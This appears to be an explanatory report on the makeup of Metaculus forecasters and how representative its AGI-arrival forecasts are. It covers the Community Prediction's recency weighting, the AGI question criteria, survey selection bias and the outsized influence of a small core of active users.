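# Who forecasts on Metaculus and how representative its AI forecasts are

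## What is a Metaculus AI forecast, and whom could it represent?

Metaculus is a public website where people forecast future events and are scored on accuracy. Its best-known forecasts are dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do the range of intellectual work that people do. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, put Metaculus under the heading "Expert forecasters" and reported that as of February 2026 "the forecasters" gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The technology news site TechBullion, in *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), called 2033 the "median expert estimate" and then gave the Metaculus figures. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander named Metaculus, prediction markets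 and hired teams of top forecasters as the older ways to get forecasts at the level of the best humans.

So people have taken the same number to be the view of forecasters, of experts and of the best forecasters alive. Each of the AGI dates comes from fewer than two thousand accounts, whose owners chose to take part.

### How the site arrives at a number

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched Metaculus in 2015. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other disruptive technologies. Metaculus has been a public-benefit corporation since 2022. Staff write many of the questions. Any logged-in user can propose others, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*, and moderators select and edit these proposals.

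On a yes-or-no question, an account holder moves a slider to a probability. On a question about a date, the forecaster draws a curve that spreads probability over the possible dates. One control moves the curve's peak and others change its shape. A forecaster who sees several separate scenarios can combine up to five curves and give each a weight. If the range has an open end, the forecaster can place some probability beyond it. Forecasters can revise their answers as often as they like until the question closes.

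The headline number on a question is the Community Prediction. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each account, gives newer forecasts more weight, and takes the median, the point with half the weight on either side. A few extreme forecasts therefore move it very little. For a date question, the site shows a whole distribution. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the harder of the two AGI questions, had forecasts from 1,741 accounts when it showed a quarter of the probability before late November 2027, half before July 2032, three quarters before December 2041, and 1.4% after 2199. Quoting only the median, 2032, leaves out this very wide spread.

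The Community Prediction gives an AI professor's forecast no more weight than a newcomer's made at the same time, and it gives no extra weight for past accuracy. Metaculus also used to publish the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users by skill, but retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction was only slightly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.107 against the Community Prediction's 0.108. (The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better.) Those questions had answers by 2021, so they are a poor guide to how skill-weighting would change a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

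Bots also forecast on the site, and some are now very good. In September 2026, an AI won the site's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Community Prediction excludes bots by default, so the AGI dates are still forecasts by human account holders.

It is hard to tell how many people are behind a current forecast, because the forecaster count beside a question includes every account that has ever forecast on it, and some of those people may not have looked at it for years. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once its owner has neglected it for 10% of the question's lifetime. But the easier AGI question opened in January 2020 and closes in 2200, so 10% of its lifetime is 18 years. If the rule applies as written, a forecast that somebody entered in 2021 and forgot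 could still count, with a small weight, in the late 2030s.

Metaculus objects to being compared with opinion polls because it asks for predictions, not preferences, and its users build up a track record as questions resolve. It also differs from a prediction market because users don't buy or sell anything. Its objection to the poll comparison is fair for most of the site, where questions resolve within months or a few years, but weaker for AGI. Neither AGI question has resolved, so forecasters can't yet check their dates against the outcome.

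### What the two AGI questions ask

The easier question asks when a "weakly general" AI will be devised, tested and publicly announced. About 1,800 accounts have forecast on it. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020; the site gives only the first name) is as much a public discussion page as a forecast. One of the "key factors" it displayed in October 2025, with 22 votes, was a joke about an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

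In its early wording, the Metaculus question was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*; the word "weakly" came later. It required one unified system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person was supposed to find easy. The system had to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. It also had to score at least 90% on a set of sentences whose meaning depends on an ambiguous pronoun, reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college-entrance exam), and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

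The harder question, open since August 2020, concerns the "first general AI system" and has about 1,900 forecasters. The prediction market Manifold copied its terms, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* preserves an older wording. Under these terms, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must also average 90% on a broad question-and-answer benchmark, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems in a benchmark at the first attempt. Finally, given a suitable robot body and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4.

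Neither question covers jobs, the economy or scientific discovery. 80,000 Hours criticized the harder one as too strict because it includes the model car task. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do most remote work without being able to assemble anything. 80,000 Hours also found the question too lenient, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to complete a long project or have a new scientific idea. In late October 2026, the Metaculus medians were September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one, and the car task may well account for a good part of that three-year gap.

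### Rationalists, effective altruists and superforecasters

Arguments about who forecasts on Metaculus keep returning to three groups.

The rationalist community is a network around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Its members try to reason well by noticing their own biases and by stating beliefs as probabilities, which they revise as evidence comes in. They have also argued for many years about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity.

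Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and the risk from AI is one of its leading causes. 80,000 Hours is part of the movement. Metaculus, as an organisation, has ties to it. Metaculus lists effective altruism among the primary subjects of its questions, and it accepted $300,000 from an effective-altruist infrastructure fund in 2021 and $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, in 2022. These ties don't show how many Metaculus users are effective altruists.

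Superforecasters are people with top accuracy in a forecasting tournament, originally the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped to create for a US intelligence research programme. Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Metaculus users are not necessarily superforecasters. The site hires "Pro Forecasters", who need at least 75 resolved questions, a year's experience and a strong record, for particular projects, but its AGI medians combine the forecasts of everyone who answers those questions.

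Researchers who compare these groups treat them separately. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar compared the superforecasters' AI dates with the experts', and included the Metaculus medians as an outside comparison. The dates all differed, partly because the questions were worded differently. The tournament question, as Hadshar reproduced it, has *Montezuma's Revenge* where the harder Metaculus question has the model Ferrari, although 80,000 Hours described the two questions as having the same definition.

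### Four claims inside "representative"

A group is representative when it resembles some population in the respects that matter, so the word means little until someone names the population. People who say the Metaculus dates are or aren't representative could be making any of four claims.

Metaculus isn't designed to produce forecasts that resemble what the public would say. A pollster chooses or adjusts a sample to match a country's adults, whereas Metaculus accepts forecasts from anyone who chooses to take part. This can create a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. 80,000 Hours suspected such an effect, writing that the forecasts come from people who seem "unusually into AI". That is plausible, since people seldom draw a probability curve over the next two centuries of AI unless the subject interests them. But 80,000 Hours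 gave no survey to support the remark, and hedged it accordingly.

The claim may instead be that the forecasts resemble those of AI experts, which is how a reader would take TechBullion's phrase. Some account holders surely work in AI, but the Community Prediction gives them no special weight. Even 80,000 Hours, despite its heading, used Metaculus as a source of forecasting skill, an alternative to asking people who know AI. For the views of AI experts, it used a survey of thousands of researchers who had published AI papers.

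A defender of the numbers more likely means that they resemble what accurate forecasters would say. This claim has more support, because Metaculus scores its forecasts and its aggregate has done well on near-term political and economic events. But 80,000 Hours warned that people with proven records on current events may do no better than others at forecasting a distant and radically new one. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts did better. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result fits his earlier view, although he reported that his own forecasts were also too slow.

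The remaining claim concerns how the forecasts come about: that they combine many independent judgements. The case for trusting crowds rests on it. Each person knows something different and errs in a different direction, and the errors cancel. Metaculus attaches the necessary condition itself, in brackets: "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". Mistakes that forecasters share are correlated errors, and no amount of averaging removes them. Some arithmetic shows how much they matter. If *n* forecasts each have an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their plain average is

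σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If forecasters' errors are independent, ρ is zero and averaging 1,800 forecasts divides the variance by 1,800. If ρ is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the variance of the average is almost exactly 0.2σ², which is what five forecasters with independent errors would give. The formula is only a rough guide to the Community Prediction, which is a weighted median, but taking a median doesn't remove shared errors either.

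Forecasters can come to share errors because they read the same things, and all of them can read the Community Prediction. Metaculus hides it for a while when a question opens, so that the first few answers don't anchor the rest, and then shows it unless a user switches it off. People also use the forecast outside the site. One team in the 2022 tournament cited the Metaculus forecast, and its good track record, as a reason for earlier AI dates and for deferring somewhat to people who had thought about the question longer. If other groups move towards Metaculus for that reason, their agreement with it is weaker confirmation than it appears.

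A group of forecasters can be accurate without being representative of the public. Suppose a town is building a tram line, and nine tram enthusiasts forecast the year it will open. They answer 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031, 2031, 2031, 2032, 2033 and 2036, for a median of 2031. A pollster asks a representative random sample of residents, who are frustrated by the roadworks, and gets a median of 2035. The line opens in 2031, four years earlier than the residents' median. The enthusiasts weren't representative of the town, but they knew about trams, and their early and late guesses offset each other.

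Now suppose that all nine enthusiasts had taken their date from the same contractor's brochure, which promised 2028. They would differ from their neighbours as much as before, but now they would all give the same date and be wrong by three years. Someone who sees only the median on the website can't tell which of the two situations produced it without finding out who the nine are and what they had read.

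## What do surveys show about the people who forecast there?

Metaculus has surveyed its users, but the public summary of its main survey, from 2023, covers what people want from the website and gives no figures for age, sex, education, occupation or country. Other forecasting projects have published such figures, but they recruited their forecasters differently.

### What Metaculus has asked its users

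In early 2023, Metaculus invited people to take its "first user survey in nearly three years". The wording implies an earlier survey in about 2020, but if Metaculus published those results, they are hard to find. A staff member posted the same 2023 invitation on LessWrong (as ChristianWilliams) and the Effective Altruism Forum (as christian). Metaculus probably advertised the survey to its own users too. Anyone who had read an analysis or looked up a forecast could answer, so the respondents may have included people who had never made a forecast.

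*Sharing Metaculus Community Survey Results* (christian, 27 April 2023) gave three takeaways. Metaculus was building features that many users had requested, including multiple-choice questions and a new way to recognise accurate forecasters. Forecasters loved "conditional pairs", which ask how likely an event is if another event happens, and how likely it is if the other event doesn't. Metaculus was also publishing more questions that resolve quickly, so that people could learn from their mistakes sooner.

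The summary doesn't give the number of respondents or the response rate. It also doesn't report whether respondents belonged to the rationalist or effective-altruist communities, or show whether the questionnaire asked about this. Metaculus offered the answers themselves as a separate download. The takeaways include opinions on conditional pairs, which is some evidence that regular users were well represented, because someone who had visited the site only once would be unlikely to have an opinion on that feature.

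The later surveys were narrower. Around December 2024, a banner on the site asked users what they thought of possible changes to a quarterly tournament (it appeared, for example, above *Will 2020 be the warmest year on record?*). In Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026), 39 developers answered questions about how they had built their forecasting bots, and 29 of them had won prizes. *Programming Prescience* (2026) reports on interviews with 15 recent prize-winners from AI forecasting tournaments. All 15 identified as male, and nine lived in the United States. But the Community Prediction leaves out bots by default, so surveying their makers reveals little about the people who forecast when AGI will arrive.

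### What researchers know about the account holders

Researchers who work with Metaculus data know very little about the people who made the forecasts. Orr (2025), in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, studied a small Metaculus tournament on when a wave of COVID-19 would peak. He put the site's pool of forecasters at about 15,000 and wrote that the platform "does not collect demographic data on the forecasters". He also couldn't get a summary of their past accuracy.

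Orr's statement is compatible with the existence of a user survey, because a site can run an occasional voluntary questionnaire without recording anybody's age or occupation when they register. In that case, a researcher who downloads a set of forecasts can't divide them by sex, country or profession to check, for example, whether software engineers expect AGI sooner than economists do.

*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) drew on 1,275 forecasts that 442 Metaculus users made on six questions between May and July 2022. Metaculus staff advertised the questions on Twitter and on a mailing list that goes to every user. The researchers also wrote personally to experts in modelling infectious diseases and asked them to take part, but only one identified themselves as having done so. Others may have forecast without mentioning it, and experts on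 AI may be keener on Metaculus than epidemiologists are. Still, very few of the invited experts seem to have taken part, which is a reason not to assume that Metaculus questions attract experts in their subject.

Metaculus describes its forecasters as a "global reasoning community" that is "often inspired by altruistic causes". That may well be true of many of them, but Metaculus doesn't include any survey figures with the description.

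### Why an opt-in survey would mislead

Even if a future Metaculus survey asked about age, work and community membership, and Metaculus published every answer, the results could still be far off if people chose whether to respond. People who use a site every day are more likely to notice a survey and care about it, and those who read the forums that advertise it are more likely to hear of it.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A forecasting site has 1,000 heavy contributors and 9,000 occasional ones. It advertises a survey on an outside forum that is read by half of the heavy contributors but only a tenth of the occasional ones.

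| Users | Number | Response rate | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy contributors who read the forum | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Heavy contributors who don't | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Occasional users who read the forum | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Occasional users who don't | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3.7% | 371 |

Heavy contributors make up 10% of the site's users but 54% of the survey's 371 respondents, and forum readers make up 14% of users but 65% of respondents. The survey alone would therefore wrongly suggest that most users read the forum.

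More answers wouldn't remove this distortion, because it comes from differences between the groups' response rates. If every response rate in the table doubled, 742 people would answer and 65% of them would still be forum readers. The larger sample would only make that wrong figure look more reliable.

Reweighting the answers by account activity, which the site records, would help somewhat. If occasional users' answers counted for more, so that heavy contributors made up 10% of the total again, the estimated share of forum readers would fall from 65% to 55%. That is still almost four times too high, because forum readers were more likely to answer than other equally active users. Correcting for that as well would require knowing how many users read the forum, which is what the survey was meant to find out.

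*2023 survey results* (2024) describes how much advertising affected the number of responses to the LessWrong census. The organiser had the questionnaire advertised in one place after another and watched how many new responses came in over the next day or two. The number rose and fell as a result.

A random sample could do better with fewer people. Metaculus could randomly pick 300 of the roughly 1,800 accounts that have forecast on the easier AGI question. If every owner replied, an estimate of the share who work in AI, for example, would be within about five percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. In practice many owners wouldn't reply, particularly those who forecast once in 2021 and never came back, but Metaculus could at least report how many didn't reply and how active their accounts were.

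Such a survey would have to sample the AGI forecasters specifically, because they are a minority of the site's users. If Orr's figure of 15,000 users still held, about one in eight would have forecast on the easier AGI question. A survey of all Metaculus users would include people who, for example, forecast only on elections and so did not contribute to the AGI dates.

### What other groups of forecasters look like

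Several other projects recorded who their forecasters were, but *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of people, collected no demographic data from the superforecasters it used. The paper calls it "reasonably certain" that they resembled superforecasters in general, and quotes figures that Mellers and her colleagues published in 2015: 83% men, 74% US citizens and an average age of 40. *ForecastBench* gives these as figures for the people the Good Judgment Project recruited. They don't describe the project's most accurate members in particular, so they are only indirect evidence about superforecasters.

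*Compromising improves forecasting* gives more detail on the same project, covering 3,067 people who forecast in teams between 2011 and 2015. Of these, 71% were US citizens and 77% had a bachelor's degree. Half had a master's or professional degree and 11% had a doctorate. The researchers noted that the participants were not representative of the general public because the project had selected them.

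Two further samples came from outside the forecasting world. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $20 a week to make at least five forecasts. *ForecastBench* surveyed 500 members of the public in addition to its superforecasters.

| Group | People | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project teams, in *Compromising improves forecasting* | 3,067 | 81% men | average 39 |
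| Paid online workers, in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* | 547 | 42% women | average 37 |
| Public sample, in *ForecastBench* | 500 | 53% men, 46% women | 75% under 35 |

Women made up less than a fifth of the forecasters in the Good Judgment Project but more than two fifths of the paid workers, although both groups were forecasting world events. How organisers recruit forecasters therefore seems to greatly affect the share who are women. The comparison can't show which difference was responsible, because the two projects differed in pay, where they advertised and when they ran.

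*Forecasting could use more gender diversity* (2023), by Tegan, a staff member at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a similar imbalance in hiring. Around 80% of the applicants for a research analyst job there were male. She pointed out that international relations, history and social science are all relevant to forecasting and have no shortage of women, so the subject matter alone is a poor explanation. One commenter on her post suggested that it takes a certain confidence, or arrogance, to look at a question about NATO expansion and assume you can answer it well. Another thought that people hear about openings through friends already in the field, which would keep a male field male. None of the commenters offered data for these explanations.

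One commenter recalled that about 30% of the forecasters in the Good Judgment tournaments were women, and another looked for the actual figure but couldn't find it. The two published figures are more reliable than one person's memory, and both are lower, at 17% and 19%, assuming everyone who wasn't a man was a woman. They may cover different parts of the project's membership.

### Why these figures can't be carried over to Metaculus

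The Good Judgment Project is the closest of these comparisons, because its members also made regular forecasts and received scores for them. But it selected its participants for a research programme funded by the US government, which may be why so many were American, while anyone in the world can register on Metaculus. The project's data also end in 2015, the year Metaculus launched. Most of today's AGI forecasters answered, or could have revised their answers, after ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. People drawn to that topic may differ from those who volunteered to forecast elections and wars a decade earlier.

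*ForecastBench* recruited a sample of the public to compare ordinary people's forecasts with those of superforecasters and AI systems. The sample is useful for that comparison, but it can't show what Metaculus users are like, and it probably doesn't represent the public well either. Fewer than 5% of its members were over 55, far below the share among adults in most countries. A third were Black and just under half were white. If Metaculus users turned out to be older than this sample, that wouldn't show that they were older than the public.

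The job applicants are even less representative of Metaculus forecasters. The 80% figure describes only people who wanted one research post at one organisation. They could apply without ever having made a forecast, and Tegan's advertisement stated that they didn't need to be experienced forecasters or even to enjoy forecasting.

Most Metaculus forecasters are probably men, since the Good Judgment Project's members were about four-fifths male and also joined out of an interest in forecasting. But the evidence is too weak to show whether the share is closer to 60% or 90%. The evidence on education is weaker still, and these comparison groups provide no figure for the share who work in AI, which matters more for judging whether the AGI dates are an expert view.

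Even a firm figure for forecasters' sex or age wouldn't by itself show which way their forecasts lean. A commenter on Tegan's post advised people who want to beat the Metaculus crowd to remember that it shares the biases of other "extremely online" communities, and suspected that this had something to do with its being male-heavy. To test this, a researcher would need to know each forecaster's sex and compare the AI forecasts that men and women made on the same day. Metaculus' forecast data, as Orr describes them, don't allow that comparison.

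## How much of the forecasting does a small core do?

A small minority of Metaculus users probably makes most of the forecasts, but the clearest count of forecasts per person comes from one tournament with a few dozen participants. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight. If it still uses its formula from earlier in the decade, the newest 59 forecasts on a question with 1,900 forecasters carry half the total weight. There seems to be no published breakdown of who updates the AGI questions or how often, so nobody outside Metaculus can say whether the same few dozen people usually make those newest forecasts.

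### Users, forecasts and questions

Metaculus users had made over a million predictions on more than 6,000 questions by September 2022, according to Metaculus' *They Say The First Million Is the Hardest* (2022). That total almost certainly includes updates to earlier predictions. In March 2023, the average question had 88 forecasters and 206 predictions, or a little over two predictions per person. The 199 questions in the site's "artificial intelligence" category were similar, averaging about 105 forecasters and 200 predictions.

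Each of the two AGI questions has over twenty times as many forecasters as the median question in a sample of roughly 850 resolved yes-or-no questions. That median was 78 forecasters, and only a tenth of the questions had more than 188.

It is harder to say how many people are active on the site as a whole. If the 15,000 forecasters that Orr counted had made all the predictions recorded by March 2023, they would have averaged about 73 predictions each, on about 31 questions. That average could come from 15,000 moderately active people, or from several hundred very active ones and many who tried the site once. Orr also didn't specify whether all 15,000 had made a forecast.

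Contests bring in new accounts in bursts. In early 2025, Metaculus reported that more than 17,000 people had registered for a contest it ran with the investment firm Bridgewater, over ten times as many as the year before. That is more than Orr's figure for the whole site. Its contest with Scott Alexander had drawn over 3,000 forecasters, double the previous year's number. Contests have their own sets of questions, so many of these people may never have opened an AGI question.

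Contest rules can also encourage people to forecast once and leave. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* offered $10,000 in prizes, based only on the forecasts that stood on 17 January. Entrants could keep updating during the year, but those updates would only affect their position on Metaculus's own leaderboards.

### One tournament, person by person

The COVID-19 tournament that Orr studied shows more clearly how unevenly people take part. Over three rounds between November 2021 and January 2022, 47 people made 471 predictions about when a wave of infections would peak in Virginia. Orr excluded predictions made before his start date for the wave and two that named a date already past, which left 401 predictions from 39 people. The mean was about ten predictions per person, but the median was three.

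A minority of the tournament's 39 forecasters made most of its 401 predictions. The median was three predictions per person, so at least 20 people made three or fewer, for a total of at most 60. The other 19 must have made at least 341, or 85%. The standard deviation was about 16, so a few of those 19 probably made far more predictions than the rest.

One small tournament is weak evidence about the rest of the site. Its forecasters had unusually good reasons to return, because the wave was under way and the tournament linked to daily case counts. In the mpox study, Metaculus users made fewer than three forecasts each on average across all six questions. The AGI questions have been open since 2020, so keen users have had six years to update their forecasts while others answered only once. Forecasts there are therefore probably split unevenly too, but the 85% figure may be far off.

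Only a person's latest forecast on a question counts toward the headline number, even if they have made thirty. A heavy contributor's share of all the forecasts can therefore be much larger than their influence on that number at any one moment.

### Leaving out one user at a time

In 2023, a Metaculus employee tried to measure how individual forecasters affected the accuracy of the Community Prediction. For each forecaster on a yes-or-no question, he recalculated the Community Prediction as if that person had never taken part, then compared the Brier scores of the two versions. If the score was better with the person included, their forecast had helped.

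This is different from asking whether the person was accurate. Suppose the crowd puts an event at 90%, one user enters 5%, and the event doesn't happen. Even if 5% was too extreme given what anyone knew at the time, the user moved the crowd forecast in the right direction. Another user can get a good score by copying the crowd but add very little. The employee found that people with better scores tended to help more, with a surprising number of exceptions.

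Most people had little effect on the accuracy of the forecast for any one question. More than 90% of individual contributions changed the Brier score by no more than 2%. Each person's effect was generally smaller on questions with more forecasters, but even where there were over 100, a single person could sometimes improve or worsen the score by 5% to 10%.

The average contribution made the Community Prediction slightly better, but the average user made it slightly worse. The first average counts every contribution equally, so prolific forecasters weigh more in it than in the second, which counts every user equally. If one user improves the prediction by one point on each of 200 questions, and nine others each worsen it by two points on a single question, the average contribution improves it by 0.87 points but the average user worsens it by 1.7 points. The employee concluded that the more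 prolific forecasters did an important part of the "heavy lifting".

He then looked separately at heavy contributors, people who had forecast on at least 100 questions. On average they helped slightly. The most helpful lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.0021 per question, and the most harmful raised it by 0.0016. The 0.0021 improvement is about 2% of the Community Prediction's 2021 score of 0.108. These effects add up over hundreds of questions. The most helpful heavy contributor lowered Brier scores by a total of 0.54, and the most harmful raised them by a total of 0.23.

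Users also tended to forecast closer to the Community Prediction as they gained experience. They may have learned to forecast better, or they may have learned to defer to the crowd, which would make their errors more correlated. The employee was surprised that entering the current Community Prediction could sometimes change the score by more than 10%. He thought such a forecast made the median "more sticky", so that it moved more slowly when later forecasters disagreed. A core of regular users could therefore influence the Community Prediction by forecasting near it as well as by moving it.

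The employee disclosed his job as a conflict of interest and called the work exploratory because he had run no statistical tests. The results also come from resolved yes-or-no questions, whereas the AGI questions have dates as answers and remain open.

Removing people one at a time can also hide the influence of a group. If 30 heavy contributors hold the same view, removing any one of them leaves 29 others to keep the median where it is. Each would appear to matter very little, even if the 30 together determined the median.

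### The best few and the rest

The same employee also removed people in groups, to test whether a few proven forecasters could outperform the whole crowd. Before each question opened, he ranked users by a reputation score that Metaculus used internally. He took the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 who had forecast on the question, and calculated one Community Prediction from them and another from everybody else.

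On questions with at least 100 forecasters, the best few did worse on average than the full Community Prediction. The top five also did worse than everyone else combined. The top 30 could beat the remaining users on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but on questions with 200 or more, the remaining users always did better on average.

The best forecasters still added something, because the crowd always did worse without them. Removing the users with the lowest reputations also made the Community Prediction slightly worse, which seems to conflict with the finding that the average user does slight harm. One explanation is that new users start with a low reputation, so this test may have removed newcomers more than bad forecasters. Newcomers may bring different information, or at least more recent forecasts.

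Much of the crowd's advantage may come from having more recent forecasts. Metaculus scores a forecast over the whole time a question is open. If five people don't return for months, their median goes out of date, while among 200 people somebody is usually updating. Paying a small team to keep its forecasts current might give a different result. The reputation score rewarded participation as well as accuracy, so the "best" forecasters weren't purely the most accurate. The sample also had few questions with very large crowds. While 1,033 questions had at least 50 forecasters, only 175 had at least 200 and only 27 had at least 600.

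On short yes-or-no questions, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted the whole crowd by skill, mostly did better than either the ordinary Community Prediction or the best few forecasters. This suggests that forecasters outside the top few also contribute to accuracy. Past performance was more useful for weighting forecasters than for excluding the weaker ones.

### What the leaderboards reward

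Some of the unevenness is deliberate. Metaculus' Baseline Accuracy leaderboard ranks users by the sum of their scores over all the questions in a period, according to its *Medals FAQ*. A user's score on a question is positive if they did better than a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability. As of November 2023, the average score on a yes-or-no question was +13. Someone who got that average on 500 questions would have 6,500 points and rank above a much better forecaster who averaged +40 on 100 questions and had 4,000.

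Metaculus wanted a score that users could "reliably increase with time, effort and skill", and designed this score partly for people who like to forecast on everything. When it announced the leaderboard, it credited these people with making the Community Prediction more accurate across the site.

A second leaderboard, Peer Accuracy, puts people with less time at less of a disadvantage. It compares each forecaster with others on the same questions and uses an average instead of a sum. When Metaculus tried ranking people by a simple average, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, nearly all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus now treats anyone with less than the equivalent of 30 full questions as if they had 30, which pulls the average from a short lucky streak towards zero. Forecasters need to answer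 a fair number of questions to do well, but beyond that, answering more doesn't in itself improve their score.

Tournaments reward volume more heavily. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total score, so a person who answers twice as many questions as a rival with the same average score wins four times as much. Metaculus squares the total to encourage people to answer every question, and to answer early.

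The scores also reward frequent updating, because a forecast keeps earning or losing points for as long as it stands. Metaculus acknowledged that this can penalize good forecasters who have little time. Someone who made an excellent forecast in January and then forgot about it can end the year behind someone who checked the news every week.

These incentives hardly apply to the AGI questions, because the easier one isn't due to close until 2200. If a question resolves early, every remaining day until its scheduled close counts as a zero. If a weakly general AI arrived in January 2030, ten years of scores would be averaged with 170 years of zeros. The best possible Baseline score on a date question is +183, and someone who held it for the full ten years would finish with about +10, less than the +13 that users average on questions with a number or date as the answer.

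The medals wouldn't help either, because Metaculus assigns each question to a medal period that ends after the question's scheduled close, and keeps it there even if the question closes early. As the rules are written, a forecast on the easier AGI question can't count towards an accuracy medal until after 2200.

People who keep their AGI forecasts up to date must therefore have some other reason, and the obvious one is an interest in AI. They may not be the people who top the leaderboards. An AI enthusiast who forecasts on only a few questions could update an AGI date every week, while a heavy contributor might have good reason to spend the time elsewhere.

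### How recent forecasts come to dominate

The order in which people last updated matters a great deal on a long-running question. To calculate the Community Prediction, Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest. It then gives each forecast a weight that depends on its number. Under the formula that the site used earlier in the decade, the *i*-th oldest forecast has a weight proportional to

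e^(√*i*),

where e is about 2.718. Metaculus still describes the same procedure, but it isn't certain that the formula itself is unchanged, so the figures below hold only if it is.

On a question with 1,900 standing forecasts, a forecast with 100 newer ones ahead of it has e^(√1,800 − √1,900), or about 31%, of the newest forecast's weight. With 500 newer ones ahead of it, it has about 0.2%. The newest 59 forecasts hold half the total weight, and the newest 100 hold about 70%.

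| Forecasts on the question | Newest forecasts needed to hold half the weight | Share of weight held by the newest tenth | Effective number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 43% | 34 |
| 500 | 30 | 70% | 84 |
| 1,900 | 59 | 90% | 168 |

The last column gives the effective number of forecasts, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If forecasters' errors are independent, the average of that many equally weighted forecasts would be as steady as the weighted average. The Community Prediction is a median, so the figure is only a guide. Going from 100 forecasts to 1,900 raises the effective number only about fivefold.

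Each person can have only one forecast in the list, but every update moves it to the newest position. Users can also move a forecast there without changing it, by clicking Metaculus's "reaffirm" button, which records it again with today's date.

Suppose 60 of the 1,900 forecasters reaffirm on the first of every month and nobody else updates or reaffirms. Those 60 are 3% of the forecasters, but they would always hold just over half the weight. If they all expected AGI before 2030 and everyone else expected it later, the median would be just before 2030, no matter how much later. If 100 other forecasters then updated during the month, the original 60 would hold only about 16% of the weight until they next reaffirmed.

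A regular core's influence over the AGI dates therefore depends on how many other people are updating. In a quiet month, a few dozen enthusiasts could largely set the median. After a major AI release, newcomers could largely set it instead, since a first forecast also counts as the newest. The median might then move even if none of the earlier forecasters had changed their minds. An outsider would need the dates of each account's updates to tell a change in who is forecasting from a change of mind.

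This weighting makes sense for most questions. An election forecast made before the main candidate dropped out is nearly worthless, and the crowd's forecast should be able to change without waiting for everyone to update. The weighting is less obviously right for AGI, where a careful forecast from last year might be better than a hasty one from this morning. The formula also uses only the order of forecasts, not their dates, so if everyone stopped updating for five years, the newest forecast would still keep its full weight.

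### Old forecasts and bots

Metaculus automatically withdraws neglected forecasts, and does so much sooner on short questions. On a question that lasts a year, the default limit is about five weeks. Users get a reminder by email first and can change the limit in their settings. In an example on the site, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the Community Prediction falls to 50%, and the earlier numbers in the graph stay the same.

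On ordinary questions, this expiry rule probably gives regular users more influence, because anyone who ignores the reminder drops out. On the easier AGI question, which has an 18-year default, the rule has almost no effect unless people have chosen a shorter limit. Old forecasts there lose their influence mainly through the weighting. With 1,900 standing forecasts, the older 950 together hold about two millionths of the weight, so a forecast made in 2021 and never updated has practically no effect once a thousand other people have forecast or updated since.

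The default exclusion of bots keeps them out of the core. This is becoming more important as bots join the same contests as people, which the 2026 Astral Codex Ten contest explicitly invited them to do. But the exclusion applies to accounts, so a person who asks an AI system for a date and enters the answer from their own account would still count as a human forecaster. If many people asked the same system, their forecasts would share its mistakes.

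## How far do the forecasters overlap with the rationalist and effective-altruist communities?

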